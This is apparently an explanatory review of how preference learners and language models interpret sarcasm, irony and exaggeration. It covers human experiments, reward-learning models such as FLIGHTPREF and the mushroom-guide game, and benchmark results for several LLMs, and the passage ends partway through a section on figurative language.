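Suppose sincere speakers never use a winking emoticon and half of all ironic speakers do. A wink would then show that a remark is ironic. But if the user types "I love it" without one, the probability that she means it rises only from 16% to 27%. At least 82% of ironic speakers would have to mark their irony for an unmarked remark to be more likely sincere than ironic.

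Emoticons can signal sarcasm well when people use them. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes an experiment by Thompson and Filik, who showed people short text conversations and asked them to make clear whether the last message was literal or sarcastic. Participants used the wink and the stuck-out tongue almost exclusively to mark sarcasm. Because the researchers had asked them to be clear, the results don't show how many people add a wink unprompted.

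Tone of voice seems to be a less definite signal. *Perception of speaker sincerity in complex social interactions by cochlear implant users* found that listeners identified sincere remarks better than sarcasm and teasing, especially when they heard no verbal context. It suggests this may be partly due to a "truth bias", the tendency to assume that people mean what they say, and notes that there is no stereotyped "ironic voice". Implants transmit intonation poorly, so the difficulty may be greater for these listeners than for others. But if listeners tend to hear sarcasm as sincerity, sounding sincere is only weak evidence of being sincere, and a sincere enthusiast needs strong evidence to be recognised as one.

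Typed messages lack even this information. Monica Riordan, who studied how people read emotion in e-mails, told the Association that readers can tell that a writer is angry but not how angry. A preference learner with the same limitation could get the sign of a weight right but its size wrong.

### Shared history

Experiments on ambiguous remarks show little sign that knowing a speaker well helps people understand her, although people firmly expect it to. Friends may therefore misread a person with unusual tastes, even if they already know that she likes early flights.

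Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, tested 24 married couples who had been together for 14 years on average. Speakers sat facing away from the others and read out ten phrases, trying to convey one of four possible meanings for each. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express irritation that someone was late, interest in their wellbeing, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. Husbands and wives understood their partners no better than strangers did, but both speakers and listeners were more confident when communicating with their spouse. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In a similar experiment with 60 students, listeners did marginally better with someone they knew well than with strangers, but speakers expected a much larger advantage.

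These experiments weren't specifically about irony, and the researchers supplied the phrases, so knowing a partner's tastes may not have helped much. The experiment with married couples was also so small that it could have missed a modest advantage. However, Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger found a similar result with e-mails. People wrote messages to convey a particular emotion, and friends and strangers rated what they thought the writer felt. Readers were especially confident about messages from friends, but again their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

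*An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* found that children understood sarcasm better in a story involving a mother than in one involving an adult stranger. This may reflect familiarity with how mothers talk, or other differences between the stories, rather than knowledge of what a particular mother likes.

Savitsky and colleagues acknowledge that closeness may help within a narrow domain, as with a chef and sous-chef who have only so many things to refer to. A travel assistant that has booked one person's flights for years is in a similar position. It could estimate how often she is sarcastic from her remarks about things nearly everyone dislikes, such as lost luggage, and use that rate where her tastes are unknown. By the rule above, it would take her remarks about early flights literally if her reversal rate was below 2%. But it would need roughly 150 remarks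 without a reversal to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, and people may be more sarcastic about lost luggage than about departure times.

### Whether speakers wait until the listener can tell

This problem may be artificial if speakers are good judges of what their listeners can work out. Irony usually works only if the hearer recognises it, so such a speaker would avoid it with an assistant that doesn't know her tastes. The reversal rate would then be low in those cases, and the assistant could safely take the speaker literally.

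Boaz Keysar described a man called Mark who makes an ambiguous remark about a restaurant to his colleague June. People who had read that Mark disliked the restaurant tended to assume that June would hear the remark as sarcastic, although she didn't know what they knew. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) suggests that writers make the same mistake because they "hear" their intended tone as they type. People who read their messages aloud in the opposite tone were no longer overconfident that readers would recognize the intended one.

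Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, tested whether people make this mistake about chatbots. In one of their six scenarios, Hannah, a student, asks a chatbot how long the cafeteria will stay open, and it tells her she has another half hour. She finds the cafeteria open in one version and locked in the other, then says, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot doesn't know what she found, and the recording used the same neutral voice in both versions. The 327 participants, nearly all native German speakers, judged whether the chatbot would take her remark as sarcastic.

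When events had made the student's remark sarcastic, 35.8% of answers were "yes", the chatbot would take it as sarcasm. Slightly more were "no", and the rest were "maybe". When events had gone well, 1.4% were "yes". When participants had to choose the chatbot's likely reply to a sarcastic remark, 82% of the replies they chose took it at face value. Petrasch and Jucks conclude that people wrongly expect chatbots to detect the hidden meaning. That is true of a substantial minority, but most people seem to realise that a chatbot would miss such a remark.

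The participants judged someone else's conversation, so the study can't show how often they would be sarcastic themselves. Some users will presumably avoid sarcasm when they expect a chatbot to miss it, which would lower r and make literal learning safer. Others will be sarcastic because they wrongly expect it to understand, or because they are annoyed and don't care whether it does. r would fall below 2% only if four out of five of the reversals in the flight example disappeared.

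## Reward learners that model how people choose their words

The RSA models of hyperbole and irony interpret remarks but do not learn reward weights. Other researchers have built learners that infer these weights from language. Unlike the sentiment-based learner described earlier, they model how a speaker chooses her words, and they infer which weights would have led her to say what she said. The results therefore depend on what the model assumes she wants and whether it allows her to say something false. The designers had sincere and helpful speakers in mind, but some of the learners can accommodate nonliteral speech better than others.

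### Choosing a flight and describing a taste

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," and that flight is also expensive. Her choice alone would fit a taste for JetBlue or a taste for expensive flights. Her wording suggests JetBlue, because she could have said "the expensive one". Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a learner that uses both kinds of evidence. It assumes that a speaker wants to get the right flight now and also to describe her preferences faithfully, so that the assistant can choose well later. The probability that she says u is

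S1(u | w, c) = λ × P_action(u | w, c) + (1 − λ) × P_reward(u | w)

where w stands for her reward weights and c for the flights on offer. P_action is high for words that would lead a listener to pick the flight she values most. P_reward is high for words that people with her weights tend to use, whatever flights are on offer. Lin and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

An example with invented numbers shows the mixture's effect. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that she likes JetBlue and that she likes expensive flights. Either taste would make her want the same flight, and "the JetBlue one" identifies it as well as "the expensive one", so P_action is 0.5 in both cases. P_reward for "the JetBlue one" is 0.9 if she likes JetBlue and 0.1 if she likes expensive flights. The mixture gives 0.7 and 0.3, so the learner becomes 70% sure that she likes JetBlue. With P_action alone, it would have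 stayed at 50%.

To train and test the learner, Lin and colleagues collected a dataset, FLIGHTPREF, from pairs of Mechanical Turk workers playing a game. One player, the user, received eight randomly chosen weights on features such as price, airline and number of stops, and described which of three flights she wanted. In later rounds the other player could guess her preferred flight or ask for another description, and both earned more for correct guesses made without help. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages.

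The researchers then gave the learner the messages from 91 of the games and checked how often it used its estimated weights to pick the right flight from three new ones. The full learner was right 59.1% of the time. A version that used only P_reward scored 57.8%, and one that used only P_action scored 52.8%. Guessing would score about 33%, and knowing three of the eight weights perfectly would score 60.2%. Modelling both aims therefore helps, but most of the benefit comes from modelling how people describe their preferences.

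The speaker is supposed to describe her preferences faithfully, but the equation doesn't require it. P_reward comes from a neural network trained on pairs of messages and weights, and it gives every sentence it considers some probability. If the training data contained many people who disliked early flights and called them "lovely", the network could learn that pattern. But FLIGHTPREF is unlikely to contain it, because players earned points by being understood. The 91 test games were also the highest-scoring ones, in which players had understood each other best. And since P_reward ignores the situation, the network couldn't learn that "lovely" means something different after a booking that the user had asked the assistant to avoid.

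One player wrote that "paying more is important", presumably as a sincere description of the game's random weights. A real traveller who said this would probably be joking. Lin and colleagues gave their learner a flat prior because all weights were equally likely, but a flat prior provides no grounds for treating a claim to enjoy high prices as ironic. The researchers suggest that future work should study people's real preferences and include what is generally known about them, such as that most people prefer cheaper flights.

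### Exaggerating to get a better result

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) compares speakers who want the listener to have true beliefs with speakers who want the listener to act well, and notes that the second kind may say something false if it improves the decision at hand. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues built a reward learner around the second kind of speaker.

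In their game, the speaker is a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and its texture: green is worth +2, blue −2, spots +1 and stripes −1, while red and solid mushrooms get nothing for those features. The guide can instruct a tourist to take a particular mushroom or describe one feature, as in "spotted is +1". She sees the patch the tourist is visiting now, but not the later ones. Her horizon, H, is the total number of patches she has in mind. She chooses her words by the rule

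S1(u | w, s, H) ∝ exp(β × U)

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where s is the current patch. U_present is the reward that the tourist can expect from it after hearing u, and U_future is the average over all possible patches. β does the same job as α in the earlier models. When H is 1, only the current patch matters.

This rule does not depend on whether the guide's statement is true. Suppose one of the three mushrooms in the patch is spotted and is the best choice. With Sumers and colleagues' settings, a literal listener who hears the true "spotted is +1" takes that mushroom about 91% of the time. If the guide exaggerates and says "spotted is +2", this rises to 99.5%. The pragmatic listener accounts for this incentive by treating a description as a proxy reward, a set of values that would make the tourist behave well but may not be the true ones. When it hears "+2", it also considers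 that the true value could be +1.

This is a form of hyperbole, but the guide exaggerates to make sure that the tourist acts on her advice, whereas the buyer in the model of kettle prices exaggerated to express annoyance. Someone who tells an assistant "I absolutely cannot fly before seven" may also be exaggerating to make sure that the assistant acts on the request.

The guide can deliberately give a feature's value the wrong sign. Stripes are worth −1, but if the best mushroom in the patch is the only green one and the only striped one, "striped is +2" sends the tourist to it as reliably as "green is +2" does. A guide with a horizon of 1 is therefore equally likely to say either. This is closer to a white lie than to irony, because it works only if the tourist believes her. If she sarcastically said "spotted is −2" about the best mushroom, a literal listener would choose that mushroom only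 about once in 800 times, so the model's guide would almost never say it.

Sumers and colleagues tested the model on 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from drop-down menus. The menus allowed exaggeration, but participants almost always chose true descriptions. This is evidence against the motive the model assumes, at least when people pick values from a list. It is little evidence about sarcasm, because the researchers had excluded people who failed comprehension or attention checks. The eight attention checks asked whether a feature was worth +1 or −1, and a persistently sarcastic participant would have failed by getting more than one wrong.

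The researchers then measured how well different listeners would choose in future patches after hearing one message. On average, a listener that knew all the values would earn 1.75, and one that chose at random would earn 0.

| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, told the horizon | 0.93 |
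| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 |

The pragmatic listener's advantage came entirely from instructions. A literal listener told to take the spotted green mushroom learns nothing about other mushrooms, whereas the pragmatic listener infers which weights would make that a good instruction. The pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal one on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. It did worse on descriptions because it allowed for exaggeration that hardly occurred. Even after a truthful "spotted is +1", it treated +2 as quite plausible. The loss is small, but it is direct evidence that a learner can do worse by expecting nonliteral speech from people who speak literally.

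The literal listener also had trouble, because a few false descriptions made it rule out the true weights. When the researchers combined it with learning from experience, they had to give the excluded weights a tiny probability to keep the calculation from failing.

*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, proposes adding a preference for truth to the speaker's aims, so that she cares about both the listener's beliefs and the listener's actions. Such a speaker would presumably exaggerate less, and she would have even less reason to be ironic to a literal listener.

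### Learning only from what people mention

Another approach learns which features matter to a person from her words, and whether she likes them from her choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a user chooses between two options and describes what mattered. If she doesn't mention a feature, the learner assumes it made no difference to that choice.

Suppose she prefers a nine o'clock flight for 150 euros to a five o'clock flight for 200, and mentions only the departure time. The learner swaps the prices and adds a second comparison to its data, in which she prefers the nine o'clock flight for 200 euros to the five o'clock flight for 150. It then fits the weights to all the comparisons, using a standard rule:

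P(prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This models how she chooses between options, but the learner has no equation for how she chooses her words. It relies on her to name everything that mattered.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, with real descriptions from FLIGHTPREF and with 36 people who judged mushrooms. The full method also used answers about which option was better on each feature. In all three tests it needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate weights than a learner given only the choices, and in the mushroom tests the benefit was largest when few features mattered. The researchers again assigned the preferences, so the participants had no strong feelings to exaggerate.

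The method could nevertheless be fairly robust to sarcasm. Peng and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 reduce each flight description to a list of ones and zeros that recorded which of the eight features were relevant. The list leaves out whether the user likes a feature and how strongly she feels about it. "I just love getting up at three" and "I hate getting up at three" should both mark the departure time as relevant, and her choice of the later flight shows which she meant. The learner would also ignore any exaggeration, but it would lose what her words reveal about the strength of her preferences and would have to infer that from more choices.

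"I'd sooner walk to Lisbon" would still cause trouble, because it names no feature of a flight. If GPT-4 marked nothing as relevant, the learner would swap every feature, separately and together. One of the added comparisons would then have her preferring the flight she turned down, and together the added comparisons would cancel out her choice.

### What a learner of irony would need

Of the three learners, only the mushroom learner explicitly represents exaggeration, and none represents irony. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' (RSA)² represents both but does not infer reward weights. No published reward learner appears to treat irony or exaggeration as a hidden variable, although one that does may exist under another name.

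The mushroom learner already has most of the machinery. When it doesn't know the speaker's horizon, it adds up the possibilities:

L1(w | s, u) ∝ P(w) × Σ P(H) × S1(u | w, s, H)

A learner could treat the rhetorical strategy r in the same way:

L1(w | s, u) ∝ P(w) × Σ P(r | w, s) × S1(u | w, s, r)

The first new term is P(r | w, s), the probability that someone with weights w would speak literally, ironically or hyperbolically in situation s. It has to depend on the weights because people are sarcastic mainly about what they dislike. (RSA)² takes strategy probabilities from outside the model, but a preference learner can't safely do this, because whoever supplies them must already have guessed what the speaker likes.

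The second ingredient is a rule for each strategy that describes how speakers word their remarks, given their preferences. The rule for sarcasm, for example, would describe how a person with a weight of −10 on early flights remarks sarcastically on one. To estimate both ingredients, researchers would need nonliteral remarks from people whose preferences they knew. FLIGHTPREF supplies the preferences but encourages players to speak plainly. A version in which the assistant sometimes booked a terrible flight, and users could react however they liked, might supply both the preferences and the nonliteral remarks.

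Adding affect would mean changing what the speaker wants. She might value conveying the strength of her feeling as well as getting a good flight:

U = (value of the listener's choices) + μ × log L0(strength of feeling | u)

The learner would then need to know how strongly people with given weights feel about given outcomes. The two terms also conflict. A sarcastic "lovely" may convey strong feeling, but a literal listener would respond by booking more early flights. The speaker would therefore be sarcastic only if she cared more about expressing herself than about her next flight, or if she expected the listener to recognize the sarcasm. Modeling that expectation requires a speaker who addresses a pragmatic listener, and another listener who interprets what that speaker says.

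### When the learner is wrong about the speaker

People learn faster from each other when one of them teaches deliberately and the other interprets her actions as teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) suggests that robots can share this advantage. But each added assumption about the speaker could be wrong, and a wrong assumption can make the robot learn less well than it would without it.

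*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with an earlier version of the mushroom game. The guide thought only about the current patch, but the pragmatic listener assumed she was planning for up to ten, so it took advice about one patch as a general lesson. When it assumed a longer horizon than the guide had, it earned less in future patches than a literal listener. A listener that spread its belief evenly over six possible horizons drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the loss.

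The danger was smaller with real people. In the later experiment, even the listener that always assumed a horizon of 4 did better than the literal listener, although a third of the itineraries had no later patches, assuming the researchers divided them evenly. The simulation shows the worst case, because every speaker is short-sighted and the listener never allows for that possibility.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, compares two such mistakes. In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but someone teaching the robot would always take the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that grass is allowed, then sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability to one third. A pedagogic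 robot, which assumes that the person is teaching, concludes that grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was just walking home.

Milli and Dragan base their theorem, that taking people literally is the safer mistake, on a ranking that always holds. U is the payoff that the person and the robot share:

U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(ordinary person, literal robot) ≥ U(ordinary person, pedagogic robot)

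The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher adapts to the literal robot, so the teacher does at least as well with it as an ordinary person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to an ordinary person.

They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or took away two points. Some participants were only collecting points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's score would add to their bonus. Each robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were teaching,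 but this difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people don't all teach the way the model assumes. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, since the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. People must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

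Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixed model that predicted people's moves much better, but its inferences did not improve. They also show that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about goals. In their example, the learner wrongly believes that two goals are equally common. One model matches the observed behaviour exactly, but a second, less accurate model leads to better inferences because its errors happen to offset the learner's mistaken belief. A learner with an excellent model of how people use sarcasm could therefore still infer the wrong preferences if it starts with the wrong idea of what people like.

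Uncertainty doesn't help if every possibility the learner considers is wrong. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies robots that learn from people who physically correct their movements. Such a robot assumes that one of its hypotheses is right, and the paper proposes that it learn less from corrections that none of them explains well. This would protect a literal learner from "I'd sooner walk to Lisbon", which no reasonable weight explains, but not from a sarcastic "lovely", which a liking for early flights explains perfectly.

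### Hearing sarcasm that isn't there

Milli and Dragan's ranking does not hold for irony. If a sarcastic speaker replaces the teacher, the second step fails, because she does worse than a sincere speaker with a literal learner. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether missing sarcasm is worse than imagining it. That depends on how common sarcasm is and how well the learner recognises it.

The danger of making a strong assumption about the speaker does carry over. Suppose that 20% of travellers like early flights and that people say the opposite of what they feel in 5% of their remarks. About 83% of those who say "I love it" then mean it. A learner that believes people reverse 30% of their remarks will put the figure at only 37%. It will conclude that each of these speakers probably dislikes early flights, and it will be wrong about most of them.

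Having the learner consider several possible reversal rates would not correct this, although considering several horizons did. For a single remark only the average rate matters, so a learner that considers many rates averaging 30% reaches the same 37%. The mushroom learner could infer a guide's horizon partly from the form of her message, because short-sighted guides tend to give instructions and far-sighted ones descriptions, but a sarcastic speaker can use exactly the same words as a sincere one.

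A sarcasm detector has the same weakness if the learner relies on it too heavily. Suppose 5% of remarks are sarcastic, and a detector flags 80% of those but also 10% of sincere ones. Out of 1,000 remarks, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95. A learner that reversed every flagged remark would misread those 95 and the 10 sarcastic remarks the detector missed, or 105 in total, while a literal learner would misread only 50. In the earlier regression, if the errors were spread evenly, the literal learner would estimate a true weight of −10 as −9, and the learner with the detector would estimate it as −7.9. With this detector, reversing flagged remarks would reduce errors only if more than about 11% of remarks were sarcastic.

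The detector is still useful if the learner treats a flag as evidence of sarcasm rather than proof. In this example, a flagged remark has about a 30% chance of being sarcastic, so it is probably sincere. On average, it supports its literal meaning only about 40% as strongly as a remark that is certainly sincere. The learner should therefore keep the literal reading but change its estimate much less than usual.

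## How language models interpret exaggeration and sarcasm

Designers of preference learners increasingly use language models, the software behind chatbots, to interpret what people say. Peng and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to identify which features of a flight a user's description referred to. A developer can also use a model to label whether a customer's message expresses approval, then train a learner on the labels. If the model takes a sarcastic "lovely" as approval, the label is wrong, and the learner has no access to the words that might have corrected it. A regular error by the model will affect the learner's conclusions about every user. An assistant that acts on its interpretation can do more immediate harm. *Sarc7* (2025), a benchmark of seven kinds of sarcasm, gives the example of an assistant carrying out a sarcastic command.

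To label exaggerated or sarcastic remarks well, a model has to detect that they are nonliteral, recover what the speaker meant and estimate how strongly she feels. A model may do one of these well and another badly. It might classify "I'd sooner walk to Lisbon" as an exaggeration without identifying it as a complaint about the flight. Or it might identify the complaint but be unable to estimate whether the user would pay 20 euros or 200 to avoid the flight. Most published tests measure only detection or interpretation.

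Sarcasm does little harm when a model only has to extract facts. *Reading with Intent* (2025) had language models answer factual questions using passages that were sarcastic but accurate. Rewriting the passages in neutral language raised scores by only 2.8% on average. Removing sarcasm is harder for a preference learner, because a neutral version of "Lovely, a five o'clock flight" has to state whether the speaker likes the flight.

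### Exaggerated prices

The most detailed test of hyperbole in language models reuses Kao and colleagues' experiments on kettles, watches and laptops. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly the same instructions as the human participants. After each buyer's remark, the models estimated how likely each possible price was, from $50 to $10,003. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

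Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro all tended to take the prices literally. The correlation with people's answers was 0.53 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT and 0.37 for Gemini, compared with 0.968 for Kao and colleagues' model. Only Claude was consistently more likely to read higher prices as exaggerated, and it matched people's answers most closely for kettles.

The models also strongly favoured exact readings of round numbers, whereas people are slightly more likely to take a number as exact if it is sharp, like 51. A learner that relied on one of these models would probably treat a traveller's rough figure as precise.

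The researchers also repeated the test of feelings with language models. In this test the real price is known, and people inferred more annoyance when the buyer exaggerated it. GPT-4o-mini overestimated annoyance and mostly ignored whether the buyer had exaggerated. Gemini 1.5 Pro distinguished more between the two cases but also overestimated annoyance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed the human pattern, overestimating annoyance when buyers gave the true price and underestimating it when they exaggerated. A preference learner that used Claude's answers as labels could therefore treat exaggerated complaints as weaker evidence of annoyance than literal ones.

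### Knowledge and reasoning

The models made these mistakes even though their judgments about prices roughly matched people's. Their answers about how likely someone was to buy each item at each price correlated with people's answers at 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.93 for Claude and 0.92 for Gemini. For how likely a buyer was to find a given price expensive, the correlations were 0.95, 0.97 and 0.78.

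Tsvilodub and colleagues then used each model's answers in place of the human priors in Kao and colleagues' equations. The resulting interpretations correlated with people's at above 0.9. But the highest correlation between a model's direct answers and these calculated interpretations was only 0.635, for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to reason with it.

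This is mostly convincing, although the researchers fitted two values in the equations to people's answers, which gave the equations an advantage over the direct answers. A listener also needs to know how speakers choose their words, and the models' estimates of this were less accurate. When the researchers replaced the speaker's rule in the equations with the models' estimates of what a buyer would say, the correlations fell to about 0.8. In an exploratory run, GPT-4o-mini completed the buyer's sentence. It gave higher prices when the buyer wanted to convey that the item was expensive, averaging 590 dollars instead of 342, but its prices for kettles ranged only from 30 to 150 dollars.

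The researchers also added a worked example to the question. In the example, Anne says that her new toaster cost 1,000 dollars. One version explains that she may want to convey the price, her attitude or both, and that toasters rarely cost that much. Two shorter versions each give only one of these explanations. The table shows the correlation with people's answers for each version. It also shows the correlation for the equations when the language model supplies all of their probabilities.

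| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example about the speaker's aims | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example about aims and usual prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example about usual prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Equations with the model's own probabilities | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The reminder about usual prices helped most, and for Gemini it worked as well as the equations. The combined example may have done worse because it ends with a question about Anne's feelings, while the shorter ones, like the test, end with a question about the price. But the two shorter examples end with the same question, so the difference in their results suggests that reasoning about prices helped the models more than reasoning about the speaker's aims.

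A developer could help a model recognize sarcasm in a remark like "I love early flights" by reminding it that most people dislike them, but the model would then be more likely to misinterpret the few people who sincerely love them.

All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may do better, but results for current models on this test do not appear to have been published. *Enhancing Hyperbole and Metaphor Detection with Their Bidirectional Dynamic Interaction* (2025) reports that larger Llama models were better at detecting hyperbole and metaphor, which is some evidence that size helps. But a learner that detects hyperbole still has to infer what the kettle cost and how the buyer felt.

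### Irony in short stories

Most tests of irony use short stories with multiple-choice answers. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested models from GPT-2 to OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on seven tasks, including irony, metaphor and white lies. In one story, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The model has to choose what he meant from four options, including that he doesn't want to listen to the arguments and that he enjoys the fighting.

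The best models, text-davinci-002 and Flan-T5 XL, were accurate overall but had difficulty with some tasks, including irony. Like people, they tended to choose the literal meaning when they were wrong.

Newer models do well on similar stories. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) adapts 50 irony stories into Slovene from PragMega, the collection that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues later expanded. It also adapts a second benchmark, with 300 questions about remarks that break one of Grice's maxims and literal remarks that break none. The table gives the proportion of correct answers. The ranges for models show their scores with instructions in Slovene and in English, and the ranges for people show two ways of averaging their answers.

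| | Irony stories | Untruthful remarks, such as irony and metaphor | Remarks that say too little or too much | Literal remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not measured | 0.90–0.92 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.93–0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.97–0.98 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.94 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.98 |
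| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.72–0.74 | 0.27–0.44 | 0.31–0.42 | 0.78–0.81 |

GPT-5's irony score is high, but the test has only about fifty stories, and GPT-5 leads the much smaller Gemma 3 by just one or two answers. Brglez and Vintar also warn that the English originals may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and there appear to be no comparable scores available for the leading models released since.

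GPT-5 falls furthest behind people on remarks that say too little or too much, which a preference learner would often encounter. In one question, a friend asks Ema how her holiday in a forest cabin was, and she replies, "It was so green." The correct answer is that the holiday didn't impress her. Her remark is true and not exaggerated, so a system that checked only for false or exaggerated statements would miss her disappointment.

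### Other languages and cultures

Models can do well outside English, but translation makes scores hard to compare across languages. In 2024 results that Brglez and Vintar cite for earlier versions of the second benchmark, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.85 in English and 0.87 in Korean, and GPT-4 scored 0.75 and 0.81. GPT-5 averaged 0.81 to 0.82 in Slovene, slightly below people's 0.84 to 0.85. The questions were originally Korean, and Brglez and Vintar found some of the English versions so poorly adapted that they had to consult other translations to work out what the speaker meant. A low score in English may therefore partly reflect a bad translation.

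Models have more difficulty with irony that depends on cultural knowledge. In *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,200 examples of "nonsense with depth" in six languages. In one, the speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit so much that he has bought all the merchandise. Models had to distinguish such remarks from ordinary sentences and pure nonsense. The best one, DeepSeek-V3, was right 81.67% of the time. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) points out that conventions also differ between cultures, so a remark that is sarcastic in one may be sincere in another. A model trained mainly on one culture's writing could misread users from another in a consistent direction.

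### Sincere remarks mistaken for sarcasm

The best models rarely misread the literal remarks in Brglez and Vintar's test, and GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better on them than people. The small model that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used was far less reliable on sincere remarks.

A model with roughly GPT-5's error rates might misread 4% of ironic remarks and take 3% of sincere ones as ironic. If 80 of 1,000 remarks were ironic, it would misread about 3 of those and 28 of the 920 sincere ones, so most of its errors would affect people who meant what they said. A learner that took every remark literally would misread all 80 ironic remarks. Reversing the meaning of the remarks that the model flagged as ironic would reduce errors as long as more than about 3% of remarks were ironic. For the weaker detector described earlier, the threshold was 11%.

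False-alarm rates could be higher in practice, because the literal remarks in the test may be easier to recognise as sincere than someone's "I love it" about a five o'clock flight. Models can also rely too much on superficial signs of sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (2025), which tests methods for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, found that some methods treated hashtags as a sign of sarcasm. Its own method misclassified a sarcastic post tagged "#womensmarch" as sincere, possibly because the hashtag was serious.

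False alarms are a greater problem in speech. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested two models that can process sound on recordings in English and Mandarin. Hearing the speaker's tone led them to label more sincere remarks as sarcastic but didn't help them detect more sarcasm. The models were responding to raised pitch and irregular pauses, which didn't mark real sarcasm in either language. When the researchers altered only the pitch and pauses, the models labelled up to 60% of sincere remarks as sarcastic, though that figure isn't an estimate for ordinary, unaltered speech. Gemini 3 Flash Preview showed the same pattern.

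*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) found that, on one of its two datasets, models given audio as well as text missed less sarcasm but produced more false alarms. Adding text or images to audio mainly reduced false alarms there, although it could also make a model miss sarcasm that was clear from the voice. If the rare traveller who sincerely loves early flights sounds excited, a model given audio as well as text may therefore be more likely to treat her as sarcastic.

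### The strength of a feeling

Models can match people's average interpretation of a phrase without capturing how much people differ. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested this with a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number between 0 and 100. On a scale from hot to cold, for example, the clue for 70 was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. The researchers tested several models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best models in each family usually had correlations above 0.9 with people's average guesses, but people's guesses varied more than the models' did. Adding RSA reasoning did not significantly improve the models' accuracy.

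The game doesn't test irony, and the researchers chose the less subjective scales. Still, the narrow range of guesses could mislead a preference learner. If a model always places "quite annoying" at about 60, but the annoyance of people who say it ranges from 40 to 85, a learner that relies on the model's figure will be too confident about each person. This is the same mistake as setting the noise variance too low in the earlier regression.

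Models may also differ from people in how they compare remarks with each other. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 211 students rate a total of 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning each one was. Language models answered the same questions. The researchers first compared average ratings for each type of sentence, then checked whether the same pairs of sentences came out as similar for people and models.

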